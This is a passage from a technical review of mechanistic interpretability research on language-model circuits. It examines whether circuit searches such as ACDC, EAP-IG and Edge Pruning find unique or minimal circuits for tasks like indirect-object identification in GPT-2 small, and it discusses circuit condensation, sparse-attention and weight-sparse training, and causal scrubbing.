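| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |

They take the tiny intersection as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core, but adding more sets can only shrink an intersection. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and would cover about 15,000 edges in total. The runs without the penalty all selected the same 20 edges, and together they stayed within a fifth of the graph.

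The model gets more than 90 percent of IOI sentences right when it runs only the 11 edges that survive the penalty, with everything else set to zero. So the 20 circuits share a very small part that is enough for most of the task, and they differ in the remaining 900 or so edges. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of these extra edges may be noise.

The amount of agreement also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. In another experiment, they ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI with two different objectives:

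| What the search tried to preserve | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs | Edges in all runs, of those in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 320 | 98.65% | 6.4% | 35 of 644 |
| The whole output distribution | 499 | 96.95% | 34.0% | 226 of 787 |

We would expect this from the made-up IOI model, where either route passes the first kind of test but only the full set of five components passes a strict version of the second.

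Chen and colleagues read the table differently. They think matching the distribution only makes the search look stable, because it forces the circuit to keep edges unrelated to the task. Some of the additional shared edges may well be of this kind. But the distribution also includes how much more probability GPT-2 assigns to "Mary" than to "John", which is part of how it performs IOI.

Even distribution matching does not make a search fully stable. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, which has no meaning in the model. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, where removed edges carry zeros instead of corrupted activations, the circuits were larger and less consistent, averaging 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared in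 every run.

### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues tried every smaller combination to find the most compact one that still worked. They arrived at a single chain:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

With everything else set to zero, this chain gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 86.7 percent of IOI sentences. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit in the intact model.

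Chen and colleagues do not explain how the chain works. The following account is an inference from the chain's wiring and other researchers' findings about head 10.7, and it still needs an experimental test.

1. Nothing reaches the head's query and key inputs. They may still contain fixed bias terms, but these are the same at every position. All positions therefore get the same attention score, and in a sentence of n tokens the last position gives each of them 1/n of its attention.
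2. The head's value input receives only what MLP 0 computes from the token at each position, so the head can still tell which names occur.
3. The head lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. The subject occurs twice and the indirect object once, so the subject's logit falls twice as far and the right name comes out ahead. This is the negative-copying shortcut from the hand-built networks.

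In the intact model, the same head has the opposite effect, because its query makes it attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Without the query, its attention spreads evenly and it suppresses "John" more than "Mary". If the inference is right, the most compact IOI circuit reported for GPT-2 small gets its answers from a head that, with the same weights, suppresses the correct answer in the intact model.

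The inference would be easy to test. If it is right, the head's attention in the pruned network should be flat. Names that are absent from the sentence should outrank both names in it, as they do in the hand-built version. The strength of suppression probably varies between names, and the circuit should fail where the head suppresses the indirect object's name more than twice as strongly as the subject's. Swapping the two names throughout such a sentence should correct the error, because the more strongly suppressed name would then be the repeated one.

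### Whether the three edges are essential

Chen and colleagues next removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all its other edges active.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. This is true of GPT-2 small, where other edges can carry the same information, but not of the three-edge circuit itself, where cutting any edge disconnects the input from the output.

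The results for cutting two edges are hard to understand. Cutting one link of a chain already stops whatever passes along it, so cutting another should make little further difference. The last two links are the strangest case. Without the direct link from head 10.7 to the output, the model is right 99.8 percent of the time, and the head's value input can affect the answer only through the two MLP layers and twelve heads that come after it. Yet also cutting the link from MLP 0 to this value input lowers accuracy to 31.6 percent, so the model prefers the wrong name in more than two thirds of sentences. Chen and colleagues offer no explanation, and someone should replicate the table before drawing conclusions from it.

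Other results suggest that the three edges matter a good deal, at least to circuits that DiscoGP finds. Removing these edges from the 20 circuits found with the penalty lowered average accuracy to 52.3 percent. When Chen and colleagues prohibited the three edges during the search, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent.

It did find circuits without the three edges once Chen and colleagues split the sentences into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject comes first. Each group had an accurate circuit with less than 3.5 percent of the edges. They infer that the three edges look essential only because researchers lump the two groups together. But splitting the sentences makes the task much easier. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can output the first name without detecting which name is repeated. The result shows that each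 half of the task can be solved without the three edges, but whether the whole task can be remains an open question.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues found similar instability in five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but they interpret it differently. In their main task, which tests copying, the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. They took the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC on three sets of sequences for each of the five conditions. This gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

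In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands share on average 36.6 percent of their edges, compared with 38.5 percent for two circuits from the same band. Most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words therefore appears even when frequency stays the same, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the circuits are specialised by frequency.

To test whether the remaining difference matters, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1.0 point. Almost all of the benefit from the supposedly specialised edges therefore extends to every kind of word.

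These edges are also replaceable. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy that the strict common core was missing. An independent importance score placed the common core well inside the selection and the one-condition edges near or beyond its boundary. When many edges have nearly equal value, small changes in the data can change which ones a greedy search picks.

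To check that their method could find specialised circuits where they exist, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLP layers. The circuits ACDC found for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent on average, and those for different rules by 21 percent. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the same tests detect separate mechanisms when a model has them.

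The evidence that all the copying circuits in a model carry out one computation is uneven. The most informative evidence is that their common core contains most of the heads known to perform this kind of copying, namely previous token heads and induction heads. Makou and colleagues also exchanged the residual stream at the last position between sequences from different bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the transplanted answer at least 94 percent of the time. These results are for the layer where the exchange worked best, which is the last layer in three of the five models. By the last layer, the stream already contains the answer, so two quite different mechanisms could pass the test.

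### Scoring by edge and by source

How different two circuits look and how well they perform also depend on which edges the test keeps. *Edge-level scoring* keeps only the selected edges. *Source-level scoring* keeps all outgoing edges of every component that sends at least one selected edge, including edges the search rejected.

For the three-edge IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, source-level scoring would test 892 edges instead of three, because it would include all 445 outgoing edges of the input, 408 of MLP 0 and 39 of head 10.7. Head 10.7 would then also receive queries and keys from the input and MLP 0, so its attention would no longer have to be flat, and the score would measure a different mechanism from the one the search returned.

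Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the edges common to all five copying conditions. Using source-level rather than edge-level scoring raised the accuracy of this common core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12 percent to about 97 percent. In the largest model, a core that is clearly incomplete under edge-level scoring therefore looks like a nearly perfect account of the task under source-level scoring.

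They recommend edge-level scoring as the main measure, which seems right for a circuit that consists of edges. Source-level scoring is still reasonable for a claim about components. For example, the claim that 26 heads perform IOI doesn't specify which connections between them matter, so keeping all of those connections tests exactly that claim. But it is a mistake to report a source-level score as evidence for a list of edges.

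Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits overlap by 4.1 percent in edges and 64.2 percent in components. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether GPT-2 has one IOI circuit or two, depending on whether they compare edges or components.

### Different prompts and repeated searches

A search can also return several circuits because the model handles different sentences differently. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced IOI separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits grouped into families by sentence template. The same head could carry quite different internal signals in different families while keeping its general role, such as moving a name to the output.

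If that is so, a circuit for IOI as a whole combines several more specific ones, and two searches could combine them differently. Two circuits could also contain the same head but use it differently. Head 10.7 in the three-edge circuit is probably an extreme case, although there the difference comes from pruning rather than from the prompt.

Some searches are much more repeatable. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models predict a living agent or an inanimate cause at the end of a sentence. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" fits an inanimate cause better. They scored each prompt by the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of about as many inanimate nouns. They then used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that reached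 85 percent faithfulness. This circuit had 1.74 percent of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7 and 13 percent in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on three different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 80 to 100 percent. This is far more overlap than in any of Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it does not show that the animacy circuit is unique. EAP-IG ranks edges by an average score and has no random starting point, so similar samples should give similar rankings. It also does not avoid edges it has already found. A penalty on overlap might well reveal other animacy circuits, as it did for IOI.

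Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful in all four models. Makou and colleagues also compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and the random circuits always did worse. A task may have many sufficient circuits, but they are still a tiny share of the subgraphs of that size.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Searches sample only a few of the possible circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) instead used groups of only 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets in each group. The study started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Such a result shows that the group matters, but not how many of its neurons are needed or whether other neurons would work as well.

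Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote their values at the last token with those from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz then measured the logit of the final answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer, in this case "Scar" minus "Simba".

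Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two such subsets shared no neurons.

These separate subsets seemed more likely to exist when the model was less confident to begin with. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4 and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at some of the results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

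Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5 when patched, and the effects add up. If the model starts with a difference of 2, any five neurons are enough to reverse its preference. There are 792 such sets, and many pairs of them share no neurons. If the difference starts at 4, reversing the preference takes nine neurons. There are still 220 such sets, but any two of them share at least six neurons. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, and only the starting difference has changed.

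This explanation is plausible because the real effects are close to additive. In the typical chain, summing the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of larger subsets well, although it overstated them by about a quarter. The number of separate groups that can change an answer therefore partly measures the model's confidence.

These subsets are also sufficient in a different sense from a circuit. Inserting the right values into any one of them can change the answer of an otherwise intact model, but none of them could answer the question with the rest of the model switched off.

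In another experiment, Yavuz showed that whether a group of neurons seems to matter can depend on the replacement value. In a model with 600 million parameters, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the same 12 neurons with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activations hardly varied between questions. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. A search that uses zero ablation would keep such neurons, while one that uses resampling would drop them.

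### Model, search or metric

Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for finding many circuits. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may really pass the same test, or the model may perform the task along several independent pathways. They think their evidence directly supports the first two and is only consistent with the third.

The same seems true of GPT-2 small. Part of the variety clearly comes from an unstable search, since ACDC returns different circuits when the heads are renumbered. Another part comes from the metric, since requiring only the right answer reduced the lowest overlap between Edge Pruning runs from 34.0 to 6.4 percent. The rest comes from the model itself, but it shows only that the model contains many subgraphs that can do the task when everything else is off, not that it uses many mechanisms when everything is on.

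Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim, and they also argue mathematically that a model should have multiple circuits. They assume each part of the model adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, so a circuit's output is approximately the sum of its parts' contributions. They divide the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two must fall into the same bin and produce nearly the same logits. If there are enough circuits per bin, two of them must also have little overlap.

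The idea is plausible, but the proof does not establish it for a model like GPT-2 small. Under its count of 13 parts per layer, or 156 in total, the model has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The proof uses at least 2ᴰ bins, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits compared. With 156 prompts or more, the circuits no longer outnumber the bins, and the argument guarantees nothing. Also, two circuits in the same bin agree with each other, but both could differ from the model. The conclusion that they match the model depends on assuming that removing parts changes the logits only slightly, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to find out.

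GPT-2 small has some real redundancy, as its backup heads show. To test whether two low-overlap circuits are another example, one could take the edges found only in circuit 1, replace their values with those from a matched sentence while the rest of the model runs normally, and measure the change in the logit difference. One could then do the same for the edges found only in circuit 2, and for both sets together. If replacing either set changes the logit difference, but the model fails at the task only when both are replaced, the circuits are parallel routes. If replacing only one of the sets has an effect, the other circuit is just something that GPT-2's weights could do. If replacing either set alone makes the model fail, the circuits are parts of a single larger mechanism, and each search found only enough of it to pass the sufficiency test.

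## Retraining a model so that its circuit becomes small

The searches described so far leave a model's weights fixed, so they cannot find a circuit smaller than the smallest one those weights contain. Another approach is to change the weights until a small circuit can produce the behaviour.

In the made-up IOI model, only the full set of five components comes within 10 percent of the original logit difference of 4. But if training strengthened A2 until route A added 4 instead of 3, A1 and A2 alone would meet that standard. This sufficient circuit of two components would leave out route B and the opposing component N, both of which the original model uses.

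### Pruning and training in turn

*Circuit Condensation*, by Sai Adith Senthil Kumar, describes a procedure that does this for one chosen behaviour at a time. It starts with every edge in place and adds a *low-rank adapter* to the model. Each original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the model uses

W + 2BA

in its place. B and A are narrow matrices that contain the only trainable numbers. In GPT-2 small they have 2.36 million entries, or 1.9 percent of the model's own parameter count. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

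Each round has four steps:

1. *Rank.* Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from averaged gradients.
2. *Prune.* Remove the lowest-scoring 30 percent. A removed edge carries its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. *Train.* Adjust the adapter for up to 500 steps to reduce the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the pruned model's.
4. *Accept or restore.* Keep the result if it passes two checks on separate data. Accuracy may fall by at most 0.05, both in the pruned circuit and in the adapted model with all its edges back. The adapted model's perplexity on a mixed set of 320 prompts may rise by at most 5 percent. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so higher is worse.) If either check fails, return to the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to 5 percent.

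Ten accepted cuts of 30 percent each would take GPT-2 small from 2,041 edges to 58, the size of its condensed IOI circuit. The graph starts with 2,041 edges instead of 32,491 because each edge runs into a whole attention layer rather than into the separate query, key and value inputs of its 12 heads. One such edge stands for 36 in the finer graph, so these 58 edges are not comparable with the three-edge chain that Chen and colleagues found.

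Step 3 trains the circuit to match the original model's outputs rather than the right answers. If the target were the right answers, the adapter could relearn the task through whichever edges were left. To match the outputs, the circuit must also reproduce the model's confidence and its mistakes, but it may still reach those outputs in a different way.

### How much smaller the circuits become

Senthil Kumar tried the procedure on four tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3 4B, with three random seeds each. For every method, the reported circuit is the smallest whose accuracy stays within 0.05 of that method's full graph. Condensed circuits had fewer edges than EAP-IG circuits from the original model in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. The geometric mean reduction was 8.1-fold.

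| Task | Average reduction compared with EAP-IG | Edges in the condensed circuit, smallest and largest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 17.7-fold | 4 to 169 |
| Induction | 18.2-fold | 3 to 404 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1-fold | 125 to 1,054 |
| Python docstrings | 2.7-fold | 3 to 1,877 |

The perplexity limit explains much of the weaker result on docstrings, where accuracy was typically still perfect when this limit stopped the pruning.

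Senthil Kumar ran the same loop with the weights frozen to test whether the reduction came from the training or only from the repeated search. The frozen version gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights. Training without pruning left the EAP-IG scores spread over about as many edges as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task, followed by an EAP-IG search, roughly halved the size of the circuits but left them 4.7 times as large as the condensed ones.

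The change is specific to the chosen behaviour. After condensation on IOI, the same EAP-IG search typically found an IOI circuit 16 times smaller than in the original model. The condensed model's circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size.

Retraining can produce smaller circuits than condensation finds. Senthil Kumar trained the adapter and a switch for every edge at the same time, which gave a circuit of 5 edges instead of 58 for IOI in GPT-2 small, within the same limits on accuracy and perplexity. This method was unreliable, because none of the settings tried gave a valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations. But the result shows that once the weights can change, circuit size depends on the training as well as on GPT-2. The more freedom the training has, the closer the method comes to a search for the smallest sufficient network.

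### Checks that a small circuit allows

Nineteen of the condensed circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven had no smaller subset that still did the task, and *Circuit Condensation* calls these exactly minimal. They are subset-minimal in the terms of Hadad and colleagues, so a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the retrained model. Seven of the other eight had one to three superfluous edges, and the eighth had 12 edges where 3 were enough.

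The sizes reported for each model imply that 17 of the 19 circuits come from the two Gemma 3 models and the other two from Llama 3.2 3B. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 58 edges, which have about 3 × 10¹⁷ subsets, far too many to test one by one.

Testing the removal of a single edge takes much less compute. In circuits with at most 8 edges, removing any one edge lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. In larger circuits, most edges lowered accuracy by less than this when removed individually. For IOI, the median share of edges that met the 0.05 threshold was 15 percent, compared with 0 percent in frozen circuits of the same accuracy.

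Senthil Kumar also removed every pair of edges in 48 circuits, which took 169,476 ablations, and compared the effect of removing each pair with the sum of the two single effects. All 48 circuits contained pairs whose joint effect differed from that sum. In 87 percent of the strong interactions, removing the pair did less damage than the sum. Two links in a simple chain also behave this way, so these interactions don't necessarily indicate backups or anything complicated.

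### The condensed IOI circuit

IOI in GPT-2 small is the best case for checking what the retraining preserved, because Wang and colleagues assigned roles to 26 heads. The table compares the condensed circuit with an EAP-IG circuit from the original model at the same accuracy, about 95 percent. The figures are medians over three seeds.

| | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 58 | 256 |
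| Attention heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads with a published role | 17 | 25 |
| Heads without one | 7 | 36 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.056 | 0.50 |

A random set of 24 heads would include about four with published roles, so the condensed circuit retains much of the known mechanism. It keeps all three name movers but omits the previous token heads and three of the eight backups. Losing some backups is unsurprising, because EAP-IG scores them while the name movers are working.

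Senthil Kumar then tested the published account by replacing the signal through which S-inhibition heads steer the name movers with its value from another sentence. The answer changed as the account predicts for 93.0 percent of sentence pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5 percent in the frozen circuit and 64.5 percent in the unmodified GPT-2 small. The same intervention on heads without a role almost never produced the predicted change.

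Wang and colleagues' account thus predicts the condensed circuit better than the model they wrote it to explain. This is probably partly because a pruned model has fewer other routes by which the original signal could reach the output. Pruning without retraining raised the intervention's success rate from 64.5 to 73.5 percent. To compare circuits of equal size, Senthil Kumar also cut the frozen circuit down to 58 edges. In two of the three seeds, it then did no better than chance on IOI. In the third it still worked, and the intervention succeeded 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.5 percent for the condensed circuit. This suggests retraining made the mechanism more orderly, but the evidence comes from a single run.

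### A description of the original or a tidier replacement

Some of the evidence that a condensed circuit describes the original model is partly a result of the method. In the median combination of task and model, an ordinary EAP-IG circuit from the original model contained every edge of the condensed circuit, while it would have contained only 8 percent of a random set of edges. The first round ranks edges in the unmodified model, and removed edges never return, so edges with low scores in the original had little chance of surviving.

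Training similarly explains why the condensed circuits' outputs closely match the original model's. Condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5 percent of test examples in the median run, and on IOI their KL divergence from it was about a ninth of the frozen circuit's. They had been trained to minimise this divergence on other examples, whereas the frozen circuit received no training.

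Predicting which examples the original model gets wrong is a more demanding test. Senthil Kumar ranked examples by the circuit's margin in favor of the right answer, and measured how well a low margin predicted an error by the original model. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means guessing. The test covered 11 combinations of task and model, all on agreement or induction, because the models make too few errors on IOI.

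| Circuit | Median score |
|---|---|
| Condensed | 0.894 |
| Frozen, cut to the same number of edges | 0.645 |
| Frozen, at the size it needs for the task | 0.981 |

The condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than the equally small frozen circuit in 10 of the 11 cases, but most of those frozen circuits were too small to do the task as well. Full-size frozen circuits that could do the task predicted the errors better than the condensed ones in all 11 cases. In four of these cases, the frozen circuit was the entire model, which trivially predicts its own errors.

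The retrained models also differ from the originals on ordinary text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose by 9 percent in the median case and by about 70 percent in the worst. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The 5 percent limit on perplexity, enforced on 320 prompts, evidently did not hold for text unlike them.

The edge count also leaves out the adapter and the computation inside each component. The adapter changes weights throughout the network, with the largest updates in MLP layers. An MLP layer could come to compute what several attention heads used to compute together. The circuit would then have fewer edges without performing a simpler computation.

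On this evidence, a condensed circuit describes a close copy of the model and consists mostly of edges that already mattered in the original. To test how far that description applies to the original, one could run a completeness test, removing the same heads from the condensed circuit and from the original GPT-2 small and comparing the changes in logit difference. Removing the name movers seems likely to produce a mismatch, because the condensed circuit lacks three of the original's backup heads.

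### Sparse attention added after training

A model can also learn to use fewer connections for everything it does, without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this by retraining the attention of existing models. An ordinary head gives at least a little attention to every position it can see. Draye and colleagues added a gate between each pair of positions i and j, which opens with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), where qᵢ and kⱼ are the head's query and key and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training then solves

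minimise: expected number of open gates, subject to: loss ≤ τ

The limit τ was slightly above the original model's loss. The loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 small and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which is about 2 and 4 percent higher perplexity. Only 0.22 percent of the connections between positions remained open in GPT-2 small and 0.44 percent in OLMo-7B. After retraining, a typical head in GPT-2 small reads nothing at most positions. The main experiments used short texts of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

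Retraining made the circuits smaller. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges to recover 90 percent of the logit difference on IOI and similar tasks. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, GPT-2 small needed 9 heads after retraining instead of 61.

The new circuits are almost certainly replacements for the original ones. On IOI and a task about years, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining. Draye and colleagues say that they did not aim to preserve the original circuit, because they regard its spread-out computation as the obstacle to understanding it. That aim is reasonable for someone who will deploy the sparse model, but less useful for explaining how the existing GPT-2 small predicts "Mary".

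### Sparse weights from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The components of a circuit in these sparse models are single neurons and channels, and each edge is a single weight.

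On 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. One circuit, with 12 components and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

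Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence that the model uses the circuit than the circuit's small size or accuracy.

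Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and lower loss, but Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to scale this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

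| Approach | Reduction in circuit size | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation for one behaviour | 8.1-fold in edges between components, on average | Perplexity on Wikipedia text up 9% in the median case |
| Sparse attention after training | 1.4- to 4.5-fold in heads, 5.4- to 97-fold in edges | Perplexity up about 2–4% |
| Sparse weights from the start | About 16-fold in edges between neurons and channels | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

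The three reductions use different units, tasks and baselines, so they do not rank the methods.

A weight-sparse model is a new model, so its circuits may not occur in any existing one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained *bridges*, which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model switched from double to single quotation marks. The effect was weaker on a second task. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the existing model by approximating its weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices. This method doesn't need a new model, but Yan, Huang and colleagues had to train the nonzero values further when they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once.

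Even within a weight-sparse model, a small circuit may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained such models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models. But pruning found a circuit even for a nonsense task, in which the correct answer is "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. About 30 components were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

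Drori's clearest example is a simplified form of IOI. The model should continue a sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", which refers to Leo. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the first name's gender or, presumably, by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. On such sentences the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs returned circuits that gave it a probability near 0.

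Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Most of these experiments used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori had switched because zero ablation gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later concluded that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, though they would have needed about 100 components even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

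## Whether minimality makes explanations easier to test

Drori's pronoun circuits can be used to argue for or against small circuits. They were small enough for a researcher to guess the rule they followed and find sentences on which the full model does not follow it. But the pruning that made them small probably also removed whatever the full model uses on those sentences.

The first argument for minimality is that trying to shrink a circuit can expose parts that do nothing. Suppose the made-up IOI model has a sixth component, Z, with no effect on IOI sentences. A researcher reports all six components as the circuit and claims that Z detects the repeated name, while A1 and B1 merely pass the result on. The six components reproduce the model's logit difference of 4 exactly, so the circuit is perfectly faithful and the false claim about Z goes unnoticed. Anyone who tries removing Z to shrink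 the circuit will find that the logit difference is still 4.

A short mechanism is also easier to refute. Someone who claims that A1 and A2 perform the task by themselves has to predict that ablating A1 reduces the logit difference to 0. In the model, the difference falls only to 1 because route B still works, so this one ablation refutes the claim. A researcher who lists all five components without explaining how they combine has not predicted what the logit difference will be after any ablation.

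Induction heads are a similar case. Elhage and colleagues described a two-head mechanism for them. Chris Olah, one of the co-authors, later wrote that they had presented it as the minimal way to build an induction head and expected other induction heads to match longer stretches of text. They did believe that the heads in their own two-layer model used the minimal version, a mistake Olah attributes to a bug in some code. Because the mechanism was so specific, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could measure how far it fell short in a model of the same type.

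The same examples can also support the case against minimality. Route A is a smallest sufficient subgraph of the made-up model, so a search for minimal circuits can return exactly the claim that one ablation refutes. In GPT-2 small, such a search is unlikely to keep the backup name movers and likely to drop the negative heads. The resulting circuit can be as far from the model's normal behaviour as the three-edge circuit, which probably gets its answers from a head that normally suppresses them.

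In one of Niels and Iván's toy cases, a model needs a component A and either B1 or B2, and B1 normally keeps B2 inactive. The circuit of A and B1 is faithful and minimal, but removing B1 lowers the circuit's score to 0.5 while the model's stays at 1. They note that completeness requires the circuit to include every backup, and that one can argue for or against this. Whether to include backups seems to depend on the purpose, since removing a behaviour requires knowing about B2, but understanding how the undamaged model gets its answer may not.

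Their other case shows a gap in the completeness test. Component A does the whole task, and two further components always output +1 and −1, which cancel. A alone meets all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria. Yet setting only the +1 component to zero ruins the full model's answer, which nobody would expect from an account that mentions only A. The completeness test misses this because it removes only parts that belong to the circuit.

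### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation by replacing everything in the network that the explanation allows one to replace. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). In outline, it works as follows:

1. State which components matter, and which feature of the input each one's output depends on.
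2. Give every component that supposedly doesn't matter its activation from a random other input.
3. Give every component that supposedly matters its activation from another input with the same value of the relevant feature.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

Step 3 makes this stricter than an ordinary sufficiency test, which leaves the components inside the circuit unchanged. Suppose the hypothesis is that A1 signals only the position of the repeated name. In "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one can replace A1's output with its output on a sentence that names Alice, then Bob, then Bob again. If the hypothesis is right, A2 still avoids the second name and copies "Mary". If A1 actually signals the name itself, A2 receives a signal to avoid "Bob", which doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John".

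Wang and colleagues separated the position signal from the name signal in an experiment on the S-inhibition heads. Judging by the results, the claim that these heads signal only position is a fair approximation but not exactly true.

Redwood Research's series of posts *Causal Scrubbing* applies the causal scrubbing method to induction in a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses. The series describes the first result as a refined understanding of induction, and the later path-patching results are consistent with that.

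However, causal scrubbing fails to reject several kinds of bad explanation. If someone claims that every component matters and depends on the entire input, the test has nothing to replace, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Vaguer explanations pass more easily, which is probably the best argument for preferring small and specific ones.

Errors can also cancel. If scrubbing makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, its average performance may not change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a follow-up by Scheurer, Lindner and others, gives examples of incorrect explanations that pass the test this way. Comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend for circuits, would catch these cases.

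A third problem is that two hypotheses may agree on all the data. "The heads mark the name that occurs twice" and "the heads mark the person who acts in the last clause" pick out the same name in every ordinary IOI sentence. Step 3 therefore allows the same replacements under both, and they get the same score unless the data includes sentences where the two descriptions pick out different names.

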